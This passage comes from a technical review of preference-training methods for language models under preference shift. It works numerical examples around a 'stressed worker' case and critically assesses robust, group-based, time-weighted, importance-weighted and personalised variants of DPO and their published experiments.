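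Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of correction. Suppose a developer knows the true margin m for a pair, has one label, and thinks the label is equally likely to have been reversed or not. The best possible guess about whether it was reversed is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 27% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3. Finding every reversed label among n requires margins of order log n. For 10,000 labels, log n is 9.2, a margin at which 99.99% of judges would agree, so correcting individual labels is reliable only when judges are nearly unanimous.

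### Mistakes and minority preferences

Methods that discount contradictory labels usually discount a minority's real preferences too. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, explicitly defines "minority samples" to include both annotators' errors and valid but unusual tastes, and its method reduces the weight of both. In one of its examples, only 7 of the 25 people asked preferred the image recorded as the winner. Reducing the weight of that label may improve images for the average user, but it also discounts a preference that those seven people really held.

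In the stressed worker's case, the 76% share for comfort could come from the uniform population, whose true share is 90%, with some labels reversed. It could also come from the mixture of comfort-seekers and pragmatists, whose share falls to 34% if the groups' proportions reverse. The table gives each method's ideal solution and its regret in both situations, for β = 1 and a reference policy that generates the two answers equally often.

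| Method | How often the policy comforts | Regret if the true share is 90% | Regret if users' share is 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | 100% | 0.105 | 1.079 |
| rDPO (ε = 0.175) | 90% | 0 | 0.687 |
| DPO | 76% | 0.082 | 0.369 |
| TPO, label part (ρ = 0.05) | 72% | 0.125 | 0.303 |
| DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.1) | 62% | 0.268 | 0.168 |

rDPO is perfect if the disagreement is noise, but it does nearly twice as badly as DPO if the groups' proportions reverse. DPO-PRO has less than half of DPO's regret after the reversal and more than three times as much if the labels were noisy. Dr. DPO ends at 100% because, with β′ = 1, its ideal policy always sides with the majority, however small that majority is. Actual training stops well before this point, but it moves in the same direction.

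A benchmark may not reveal the harm to the minority. Dr. DPO also beat DPO on HH-RLHF's original labels, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that those labels contain noise. This is plausible, but their test measured how often a model's preferences matched labels from the same dataset. A method that follows the majority's labels more closely could score well even if the minority's labels were sincere.

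The training labels cannot settle the question either. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous yes-or-no labels for a pair reveal only the overall share of people who chose each option. An even split could come from people who choose at random, from two camps with firm and opposite views, or from people who see no difference but have to pick an answer. Any test that uses only these labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases it is meant to tell apart. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example, in which many types of user with definite preferences together produce the same labels as indifferent users.

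Asking the same judges twice can separate some of these cases. In both of the stressed worker's populations, two different judges disagree 36.5% of the time. In the uniform population, where the errors are random, one judge asked twice also gives different answers 36.5% of the time. In the mixed population, one judge does so only 20.8% of the time, because comfort-seekers mostly choose comfort again and pragmatists mostly choose practical advice again. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement between people. Letting judges decline to choose identifies the forced choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also reports an argument for richer feedback when groups with different preferences share a dataset.

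Measuring this separately for every pair would require many repeated judgements. The guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,000 to tell whether one pair's disagreement is above or below a chosen threshold when the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.1 from the threshold. Their simulations needed 64 or fewer, but even that is far more than would be practical for each pair in most datasets. Averaging the gap over a sample of pairs requires far fewer judgements, and a developer could use the average to tell whether the dataset as a whole contains mostly noise or mostly lasting disagreement.

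A judge who labels the same item again may remember the first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. They may also misread the instructions the same way each time. Disagreement that persists across repeated labels is therefore a reason to check who disagrees and why before reversing any labels, but it doesn't prove that every minority label reflects a preference the policy should serve.

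## Using what is known about the shift

A developer who knows which judges disagree, or when each judgement was made, no longer has to guard against every nearby distribution and can train for the preferences that users will probably have at deployment. This can recover more reward than a cautious policy would, but it can also do more harm if the information is wrong.

### Group labels

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that every record names the judge's group. They add the group to the prompt and minimise the loss of the worst-served group:

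min over π of [ max over g of (average DPO loss on group g's records) ]

No mixture of the recorded groups can have a higher loss than the worst group alone, so the ambiguity set contains exactly those mixtures. TPO also shifts weight between groups, but only up to a limit.

Naming the group in the prompt can matter more than the worst-case objective. In the stressed worker's case, a flexible policy given the group can fit both the comfort-seekers' 90% preference for comfort and the pragmatists' 20%, so the worst-case objective changes nothing. Without the group in the prompt, the best worst-group policy again has an implied probability of 50%. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, its regret is 0.054 if the groups' proportions reverse, compared with 0.369 for plain DPO. If the proportions stay the same, its regret is 0.158 and plain DPO has none.

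The algorithm alternates between the group weights and the policy:

1. Give each group g a starting weight α_g.
2. Draw a record at random and compute its DPO loss ℓ.
3. Multiply the weight of its group by exp(η · N · ℓ / N_g), where η is a step size, N the number of records and N_g the number in that group. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the record's loss, multiplied by N · α_g / N_g, and return to step 2.

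The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups appearing less often. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss after T steps is within order 1/√T of its minimum. This result covers training only a model's last layer.

The weights depend on the total loss so far, so a lasting gap between two groups keeps moving weight to the one with the higher loss, even if the policy cannot reduce that loss any further. A policy that fits both groups perfectly has a loss of 0.325 for comfort-seekers and 0.500 for pragmatists, because pragmatists agree with each other less. With η = 0.01 and equal starting weights, pragmatists would have about 85% of the weight after 1,000 steps. A group of careless judges who choose at random would gain weight even faster, because no policy can bring their average loss below 0.693.

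The main test used GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 records per country. Ramesh and colleagues recorded each country's most popular option as the winner and a random other option as the loser. They trained Gemma 2B with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared error to pull every margin towards a fixed target. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst-served country than plain IPO did. The robust version gave extra weight to two countries whose answers the model ordered poorly before preference training. It may therefore have helped by giving more weight to difficult groups rather than by resolving a conflict between groups. Ramesh and colleagues report little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

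### Groups that nobody has labelled

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the judges' choices, which requires a dataset that records who made each choice. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each judge to the reward model that best predicts that judge's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned judges, and repeats. Reinforcement learning then trains a single policy for everybody. Each step finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

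The MaxMin paper motivates its method with what it calls an impossibility result, a lower bound on a group's loss when the policy is trained on a single reward fitted to everyone. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. By the regret identity, a group loses something under any policy except its own best one. Like training on a single reward, MaxMin gives all users the same policy, so it can only change how the loss is divided among groups.

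MaxMin's choice of the worst-off group also depends on a constant in each group's reward that preference data don't determine. Suppose the constants are set so that the two answers to the stressed worker have an average reward of zero for each group. With β = 1, the max-min policy then comforts the worker 50% of the time. If the constants are instead set so that each group's less preferred answer has a reward of zero, the policy comforts the worker 39% of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed.

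In a first test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated judges preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so this test was easier than one in which they conflict.

A larger test used Tulu 2 7B. GPT-4 simulated judges from pairs of groups, with different instructions for each group. When both groups had the same number of judges, a single reward model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When the other group had ten times as many judges, accuracy on the smaller group fell to 42.0%. The clustering put every judge in the right group after four rounds. For the first pair of groups, MaxMin's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time with one group and 60.0% with the other, compared with 55.1% and 45.1%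 for a single-reward policy trained on the ten-to-one data.

However, the clustering used equal numbers from each group, so a single reward trained on equal numbers is a fairer comparison. The policy trained on that reward won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. For the other two pairs of groups, MaxMin led it by less than three percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

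Wrong group labels can be worse than none. Suppose a policy has learned both groups' preferences correctly, but the developer tells it the wrong group for some users. With β = 1, a pragmatist labelled as a comfort-seeker has a regret of 1.15, compared with 0.73 under plain DPO's pooled policy. A comfort-seeker labelled as a pragmatist has a regret of 1.36, compared with 0.08 under the pooled policy. Because the pooled policy already serves the comfort-seeking majority well, they do worse on average with labels once more than 6% of them are mislabelled. Pragmatists do better with labels until their error rate reaches 63%.

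### Dates

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use the date of each judgement. They let the reward change over time, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t))

NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO) targets the reward at deployment time T. It multiplies the DPO loss of a pair judged at time t by γ^(T−t−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. The exponent is the pair's age, which is zero for the newest pairs. With γ = 0.95, a pair's weight halves about every 13.5 time steps.

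Discounting old pairs reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an average with the same random error. Suppose 10,000 pairs are spread evenly over 100 time steps. With γ = 0.95, the weights of the 100 steps add up to 19.9 and their squares to 10.3, so the effective number of steps is 19.9²/10.3, or about 38.5. At 100 pairs per step, the effective sample size is about 3,850 pairs, and random errors are about 1.6 times as large as they would be if all 10,000 pairs were weighted equally.

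Son and colleagues prove a regret bound for log-linear policies, with regret measured in average reward. For n pairs, d features and T time steps, and leaving out constants, it is the sum of two parts:

limited data: √(T(1 − γ)) · √(d/n)

drift: B · √(d/(nT)) / (1 − γ)

Here B is an upper bound on the total distance the preference parameters move over the period. A smaller γ increases the part of the error bound due to limited data and reduces the part due to drift. With γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), the error bound shrinks as d · √B · n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

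This bound fails in some cases that its assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay the same during training and change just before deployment. B is then the size of that one change, however long training lasts, so the bound goes to zero as the dataset grows. But no label reflects the new preferences, so the regret does not go to zero. The proof bounds a sum over time steps without accounting for how much preferences changed at each step. The rate is more plausible when drift is spread evenly over the training period. Even then, if preferences keep moving at a constant speed, B grows in proportion to T and the bound grows too.

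In the main test of a sudden change, Son and colleagues assigned 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs at random to 100 time steps. The reward model PairRM labelled the pairs from before the change, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the later pairs and the test set. The table shows how much of the training weight is on ArmoRM's labels when γ = 0.95. The last row shows a later change that they did not test.

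| First step with new preferences | Weight on new labels, DPO | Weight on new labels, NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |
| 91 | 10% | 40% |

If the two reward models disagree on every pair, NS-DPO gives the new preferences a majority of the weight in the first three rows, and DPO never does. Son and colleagues' results fit this calculation. They trained Llama 2 7B and measured how often the policy's implied reward ordered two test answers correctly. NS-DPO stayed above 50% in all three cases and led DPO by up to 20 percentage points when the change was late and affected most pairs. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. They also did equally well when there was no change, so the smaller effective sample did little harm in that test.

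Son and colleagues tested gradual change by moving GlobalOpinionQA preferences from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over the middle third of the period. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, and DPO's was around 55%. Adding the date to the prompt did not help DPO much, perhaps because training never included the deployment date. On HH-RLHF prompts, with labels that moved gradually from a helpfulness reward to a safety reward, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points.

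Some of these tests gave NS-DPO more information than a developer would have. For sudden changes on HH-RLHF, Son and colleagues chose γ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which gives 0.76 for a change at step 81. A developer who knew that date could discard the older pairs. However, in a small simulation, accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so a rough guess at γ may be enough.

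NS-DPO relies on the newest judgements being the closest to what users want. If the developer has hired a new labelling company whose judges are less like the users, NS-DPO gives those judges the most influence. It also gives too much weight to recent judgements made during a temporary change in preferences that is over by deployment. Real preferences may also move more slowly than the simulated ones, since most returning PRISM participants still endorsed their own descriptions of good AI behaviour after two years.

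### A sample of users' preferences

With a sample of judgements from the deployed users, a developer can estimate how common each kind of record is among them. Importance weighting gives each training record z the weight

w(z) = p_users(z) / p_train(z)

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) reviews the method. Averaging w(z) · ℓ(z) over the training distribution gives the average loss among users, because p_train cancels. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, apply this to DPO. Their method, IW-DPO, minimises

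(1/n) Σ w(zᵢ) · ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

with weights estimated from log-probabilities on the training data and on a validation sample from the target. A record includes its prompt, answers and label, so the developer need not say which of them has changed. But a sample of users' prompts alone would not reveal a preference shift.

In the stressed worker's case, comfort wins 76% of training judgements and 34% of users' judgements. Each training judgement in favour of comfort therefore gets a weight of 0.34/0.76 = 0.45, and each one in favour of practical advice gets 0.66/0.24 = 2.75. The weighted share for comfort is then exactly 34%, and with unlimited data DPO has no regret. KLDPO and DPO-PRO do not use the direction of the shift, so they could never have moved the policy past 50%. Weighting reduces the effective sample size to 51% of the data.

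The method becomes unreliable when the training judges rarely express the users' preferences. If only 1% of them had chosen practical advice, each of those judgements would need a weight of 66. In a dataset of 10,000, about 100 records would carry two thirds of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 230. If nobody had chosen it, neither weighting nor KLDPO could recover that preference. The estimated weights might still look harmless, because the weighted loss covers only the records that exist.

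Errors in the weights also carry over to the policy. If the users' sample puts support for comfort too high, at 60%, DPO fits 60%. *Generalizing Importance Weighting* adds that no known estimator of the weights is unbiased, although the weighted loss approaches the right value if the estimated weights approach theirs. The sample must therefore be large enough to estimate the weights well. If it is very large, the developer could train on it directly, so weighting is most useful for samples of intermediate size.

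A poster on IW-DPO describes three tests, all with some target data in the training set. In the first, the training data included harmful answers, and the target answers were harmless. In the second, the training data mixed questions about science fiction and science, and the target was science. The third mixed labels from American and Indian judges, with Indian judges as the target. Win rates improved less in the third test, which is the closest to preference shift, than in the first two.

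### A classifier in place of the weights

DoRA, the method of Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, combines weighting with robust training. A classifier estimates the probability c that an answer comes from the target distribution. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of target and other answers, Bayes' rule turns c into the ratio c/(1 − c), which is the importance weight of the answer. An average over a record's answers gives the record a factor h, and DoRA minimises

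λ · log( average of exp(h · ℓ/λ) )

With h = 1 for every record, this is the KL-robust loss behind KLDPO. Otherwise, a record needs both a high loss and a high h to receive much weight. For example, if two records each have a loss of 1.5, but one has h = 1 and the other h = 0.2, the gradient with λ = 1 gives the first about 17 times as much weight, while KLDPO would weight them equally. This should keep mislabelled or irrelevant records from dominating, as they can under KLDPO.

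The factor is sensitive to overconfident classifiers. Increasing c from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ratio from 9 to 99, so Zhu and colleagues add a constant to the denominator to keep h below the number of answers per prompt.

A more serious limitation is that the classifier learns the original judges' preferences. In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues labelled the answers those judges chose as target and the answers they rejected as non-target, so DoRA moves training towards the judges' taste. That is sensible for filtering out poor synthetic answers, but it provides no information about users who would choose differently.

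The gains on HH-RLHF were small. With Llama 3.1 8B, DoRA's win rate was 75.4%, compared with 72.9% for DPO, 74.2% for rDPO and 73.0% for Dr. DPO. With Mistral 7B, the win rates were 75.4% for DoRA, 74.8% for DPO and 77.8% for rDPO. Zhu and colleagues write that DoRA lost the fewest comparisons of all the methods, but with Mistral it lost 21.4%, more than rDPO's 20.0%.

### Prompts without preferences

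Developers often have users' prompts but no preference judgements for them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, test pseudo-labels, which are preference labels created for the new prompts with the help of a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher answers each prompt, and its answer counts as the winner over an existing answer from the dataset, without anyone comparing the two.

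Pseudo-labelling mainly addresses prompt shift. In the largest test, the labelled data were summaries of Reddit posts and the target was summaries of news articles. An AI judge compared the trained model's summaries with human-written ones. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO on the Reddit preferences, won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 58.1% on news articles. Adding pseudo-labels for the news articles raised the latter figure to 78.5%.

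Karouzos and colleagues also made pseudo-labels for the Reddit posts, to separate the benefit of the teacher from that of the new prompts. Training on these labels raised the win rate on news to 62.9%. Of the total gain of 20.4 percentage points, the teacher's better writing therefore accounts for about 4.8 and the news prompts for 15.6. Using a tenth of the pseudo-labelled data gave a win rate of 77.1%, almost as high as using all of it. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the teacher's news summaries did better than DPO, at 83.4%, so the comparisons may have added nothing.

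Training on pseudo-labels made the summaries less varied. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how different their meanings were, on a scale where 0 means identical. The score was 0.24 for DPO on the Reddit preferences and 0.07 to 0.08 for DPO and similar methods on pseudo-labels. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", close to the teacher's rate of 10.5%, compared with only about 0.2% of the human summaries. The judge did not penalise the repetition, since each summary was fluent when read alone.

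A second test comes somewhat closer to preference shift because it moved from questions on an engineering forum to questions on a cooking forum, where people expect a different kind of answer. A general AI judge detected little difference between the forums, partly because it accepted cooking advice written like an engineering explanation. When Karouzos and colleagues prompted the judge to penalise such mismatches, the win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6% for the model trained only on engineering preferences and rose from 75.5% to 79.0% for the pseudo-labelled model.

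Pseudo-labels help with preference shift only to the extent that the teacher's preferences match the users'. If the teacher answers the stressed worker with comfort, the practical answer is labelled as worse on every such prompt, even if every user wants it. The evaluation might not reveal the problem, because the judge is also an AI model and may share the teacher's preferences.

### The individual user

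People within a group also disagree, and Gârbacea argues that models should learn each person's preferences instead of an average. One design splits the reward into a shared part and a personal part. Another stores a small set of extra model weights for each user, and a third puts the user's past conversations or stated preferences in the prompt. Using the prompt requires no extra training, but space is limited and the effect is mostly on surface style. Separate weights can change behaviour more deeply, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of these sets on a single graphics processor.

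Gârbacea's main claim is that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. The stressed worker's case suggests that this can be true on average but not for every person. Suppose the developer knows the two groups' preferences and proportions but not who belongs to which group. If a new user chooses the practical answer once, then by Bayes' rule the probability that this user is a pragmatist rises from 20% to 67%, and the predicted probability that they will prefer comfort falls from 76% to 43%. After a second practical choice, the predicted probability of preferring comfort falls to 24%.

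With β = 1, updating on one choice lowers average regret from 0.73 to 0.32 for pragmatists and from 0.08 to 0.07 for comfort-seekers. But one comfort-seeker in ten chooses the practical answer first, and regret for these users rises to 0.67. Treating the choice as uncertain evidence therefore works better than assigning the user firmly to a group. Real users differ in far more than one way, so they would need to make many more choices.

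The measured benefits vary a lot. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. The gain of 1.46 points out of 100 in PRISM-X is a better guide to chatbot preferences, although it comes from a single method of personalisation.

There are several objections to the effort of personalisation: current models already satisfy most users, separate models cost money, and better general abilities might help everyone more. Gârbacea replies that average satisfaction doesn't show which people the model serves badly, and that users cannot miss a better model they have never tried. This is a good reason to measure the loss by group, but it doesn't establish that the loss is large.

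Gârbacea answers another objection, that preferences are too unstable to learn, by arguing that some last longer than others and that a system can update them at different speeds. A liking for technical detail, for example, lasts longer than a preference for how much detail to get in an emergency. This is reasonable, but the system has to work out which kind of preference it is observing. A personal reward fitted to last year's choices can suffer preference shift like any other reward. Gârbacea also warns that a model that satisfies current preferences too well may keep people from developing new ones.

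The most serious objection is manipulation. A model with data on a person's values and weaknesses can generate the argument most likely to persuade them, and it can infer political views or health conditions from apparently harmless choices. Gârbacea replies that serving everyone the majority's preferences is also a kind of manipulation, because it makes people more alike. This reply is weak because a shared model does not need a detailed record of anyone's vulnerabilities.

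The more convincing answer is Gârbacea's proposal to limit what a model may personalise. The model could freely adapt its tone, length and technical level, and users could inspect, correct or delete what it has learned about them. Facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone, which also answers the objection that personalisation would destroy shared standards. Emotionally charged conversations would fall between these two categories and need extra safeguards. The stressed worker's request is hard to classify this way, because comfort is partly a matter of tone, but a user who always receives comfort may never be advised to talk to a manager.

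## Experiments in which the test reward is moved away from the training reward

An experimenter who uses a reward model in place of judges can control a preference shift exactly, by labelling the training data with one reward and scoring the trained policy with another. Xu and colleagues tested WDPO and KLDPO this way, and Sahu and Wells repeated two of the tests with their DRO-REBEL methods added. Both groups found that DPO loses reward as the test reward moves away from the training reward, and that the robust methods do better under the shift. The finding about DPO is well supported, but it is much less clear why the robust methods did better, because the experiments lack the comparisons needed to distinguish the effect of robustness to preference shift from that of ordinary regularisation.

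### Anger and fear

In the smallest test, the judge is a copy of GPT-2 that scores a text from 0 to 1 for each of five emotions. Xu and colleagues trained it on passages made by joining up to three texts from the public Emotion dataset and merging their labels, so one passage could count as both angry and fearful. The judge reached 84% accuracy. A second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same texts, served as the reference policy. It generated two continuations from the first four tokens of a text.

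The training reward was 0.1 · anger + 0.9 · fear, the linear mixture with α = 0.1. The winning continuation was drawn at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model under this reward. A purely fearful text therefore beats a purely angry one 69% of the time, as in the earlier two-answer example. Each method trained for 40 epochs (passes through the data) with β = 0.1. The test varied α from 0 (only fear counts) to 1 (only anger counts).

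DPO did best close to the training mixture and much worse as α rose. KLDPO (τ between 0.5 and 1) and WDPO (ρ₀ between 50 and 100) kept a stable reward over the whole range and beat DPO under the shift. A geometric mixture of the two emotions gave the same pattern. Xu and colleagues published these results only as curves, with rewards from about 0.45 to 0.75 for linear mixing and from about 0.4 to 0.7 for geometric mixing.

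The lower end of that range is surprisingly high. At α = 1 the reward is the average anger score, so even a DPO model trained almost entirely for fear wrote texts with an average anger score of about 0.45 or more. In the two-answer example, where an answer is either angry or fearful, the ideal DPO policy with β = 0.1 would get a reward near zero at α = 1. Real texts can express both emotions, so the two objectives conflict much less than one would expect from the labels "anger" and "fear".

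The geometric results support the same conclusion. For a text with a fear score of 0.9 and an anger score of 0.01, the reward falls from 0.81 at α = 0.1 to 0.10 at α = 0.9 under linear mixing, and from 0.57 to 0.02 under geometric mixing. If many texts had been this one-sided, the geometric curves would have reached much lower values than the linear ones, but the two sets of curves cover nearly the same range.

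A more serious problem is that the plots omit the starting model. If that model's average anger and fear scores were similar, its line would already be fairly flat, and a method that barely changed the model would look stable too. To be usefully robust, WDPO and KLDPO would have to score higher than both DPO and the starting model after the shift, but the published comparison covers only DPO.

### The repetition by Sahu and Wells

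Sahu and Wells ran the emotion test with seven methods: DPO, WDPO, KLDPO, plain REBEL, and REBEL with Wasserstein, KL and χ² ambiguity sets. They kept GPT-2, the two emotions and α = 0.1, but collected new answers from the current policy during training, in 40 rounds of 64 pairs. DPO therefore learned here from its own recent answers instead of a fixed dataset.

DPO and plain REBEL again earned high rewards at the training mixture and lost reward steadily as α moved away from it. WDPO and KLDPO were only modestly more robust than DPO, a weaker result than Xu and colleagues reported for them. The robust versions of REBEL did better, and the χ² version was the most stable. These results are also available only as curves.

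The test used 64 prompts, which is too few to detect small differences. If the rewards of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 64 texts has a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.05. A gap of 0.05 between two robust methods could therefore easily be chance, and rewards in the original linear plots cover a range of only 0.3.

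The paper is also inconsistent about the judge. Its main text describes separate scores for five emotions, as in the original test. Its appendix describes a classifier that sorts each text into one of six emotions and uses the class probabilities as rewards. Those probabilities add up to one, so a text that gains in fear must lose in another emotion, and a policy with a flat line could never earn more than 0.5. With separate scores, a text can score high on both emotions, and a flat line could be as high as 1. The classifier would be a much harder test of robustness, but a reader can't tell which judge produced the curves.

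One further test of WDPO on the Emotion dataset had mixed results. Jian and Yang measured how often policies trained with WDPO and DPO ordered pairs correctly after a shift between two rewards. WDPO scored 84.0% against DPO's 82.9% with Qwen2.5 0.5B as the base model, but 85.3% against DPO's 86.9% with Llama 3.2 1B.

### Objectives that rise together

The next test uses ArmoRM, the reward model that Son and colleagues used to label their later preferences. It scores an answer on 19 objectives, such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and can also combine them into one overall score. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct write two answers to each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, and labelled the pairs with an equal mixture of two objectives. They did this for three mixtures:

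- truthfulness and complexity
- helpfulness and coherence
- correctness and helpfulness

They then scored every policy on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and the overall ArmoRM score. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores for all three mixtures. All five scores were unseen in training for the first mixture, which shares no objective with the test. Four were unseen for the second, which shares only coherence (its helpfulness score is a different one, based on UltraFeedback). The paper describes three of the five as unseen, which is accurate only for the third mixture.

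This is weak evidence about preference shift, because more correct answers are usually also more helpful and more coherent. The test reward differs from the training reward, but both probably give the higher score to the same answer on most prompts. The two-answer example showed that such a shift does little harm.

For the third mixture, the robust methods also beat DPO on correctness and helpfulness, the two objectives in the training reward. A policy trained to be robust to other preferences should normally get somewhat less reward on the original ones. If it does better on those as well, DPO must have fitted its training reward poorly, through over-optimisation or some other fault in training. All the models in this test were trained for four epochs, whereas in the leaderboard test described below, DPO did best after two.

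In a follow-up, Xu and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of two objectives and then moved the weights in both directions at test time. With honesty and complexity as the objectives, both robust methods clearly beat DPO at both ends. Each method's reward is linear in the weight, so a method that is ahead at both ends is also ahead in the middle, where there is no shift. The result is therefore a general improvement over DPO and isn't specific to changed preferences.

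Sahu and Wells repeated the ArmoRM test on 128 prompts. DPO and plain REBEL did noticeably worse on honesty, coherence and the overall score, which were not part of training. WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of the loss, and the robust REBEL methods recovered more. The differences between REBEL and DPO here can't be attributed to robustness alone, because REBEL also learns from the size of the reward gaps.

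### HH-RLHF as an unseen target

Both tests so far use the same reward model for training and testing, with different weights. Sahu and Wells also ran a test with human labels as the target. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, the policy wrote ten answers, and the ones with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores became a training pair. The test set was a sample of at most 1,024 pairs from HH-RLHF, which no policy had trained on, according to the main text.

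In this test, a "win" means that the probability of the human-preferred answer relative to the rejected one is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The table gives the percentage of wins.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
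| REBEL, χ² | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The reported margins of error are between 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points. WDPO's lead over DPO is about that size, and KLDPO's lead is 2.0 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one. WDPO and KLDPO are ahead of DPO for both models, so they may well have a small real advantage. The robust REBEL methods lead more clearly, by 4 to 5 points over DPO and about 2 to 3.5 over plain REBEL.

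A win in this test means that the policy ordered two existing answers correctly. Nobody read the policies' own answers, which could still be poor. The prompts, the source of the answers and the judges all changed at once, so the results don't show how much of any loss came from the change in preferences. Sahu and Wells also didn't measure how often ArmoRM disagrees with the HH-RLHF annotators, which would give the size of the shift.

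The highest scores are also suspicious. HH-RLHF annotators agree only about 63% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match at most about 75% of individual labels. All three robust REBEL methods exceed this limit, although according to the main text they never trained on the dataset. The limit may be too low, because the agreement figure is rough and the sampled pairs may have been easier than average. But the appendix says of the HH-RLHF data outside the test sample that "The remainder forms the training set", which seems to contradict the main text. If any policy did train on HH-RLHF, the experiment did not test that policy on an unseen target.

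### The leaderboard and the DPO baseline

The largest experiment by Xu and colleagues uses the same kind of training data, with the best and worst of ten answers according to ArmoRM. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which has six benchmarks. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article about the leaderboard, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options, GPQA covers PhD-level science, and MuSR contains long puzzles such as murder mysteries. The other three are MATH, which contains hard maths problems, BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

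Most of these tasks, such as maths problems, have correct answers that are the same for every population of users. The leaderboard is therefore useful for checking whether preference training damaged a model's abilities, but it provides no information about users who would rank the same two answers differently.

KLDPO appears to win by a large margin on the 8B model, except on MuSR. The table also includes plain DPO as Jian and Yang trained it on the same base model, also with ArmoRM labels. All scores are percentages.

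| Benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 72 | 75 | 75.4 |
| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51 | 51.1 |
| MATH (hard) | 3 | 24 | 22 | 19.5 |
| GPQA | 29 | 29 | 31 | 30.0 |
| MuSR | 44 | 34 | 36 | 38.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 37 | 37 | 36.8 |

The DPO model that Jian and Yang trained scores about the same as KLDPO on nearly everything, though it is a little worse at maths and a little better on MuSR. The two groups used different training runs and possibly different test settings, so small gaps are not meaningful. But the gap between 3% and 19.5% on the same kind of maths problem is too large to ignore. Most of KLDPO's apparent advantage for this model comes from a weak DPO baseline.

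Scores for the model without this extra training support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists Llama 3.1 8B at 23% on the hardest level of MATH. Accenture's model catalogue page, *llama 3.1 8b instruct*, lists an IFEval score of 80.4. Both figures come from different test set-ups, so they are only a rough guide. Taken at face value, they suggest that KLDPO left the model's maths score about where it started and lowered its IFEval score somewhat, while DPO lowered IFEval much further and almost eliminated correct answers in maths. This suggests that KLDPO did less damage than DPO, but not that it taught the model anything that generalises better.

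The DPO model scored between 2% and 5% on each of the seven maths subjects, including 5% on prealgebra, where KLDPO scored 41–42%. A model that had become worse at maths would probably still do better on prealgebra than on harder subjects. Near-zero scores in every subject look more like the result of a change in how the model presents its answers, for instance one that stops an automatic marker from finding them. Xu and colleagues don't investigate this, so this explanation is a guess.

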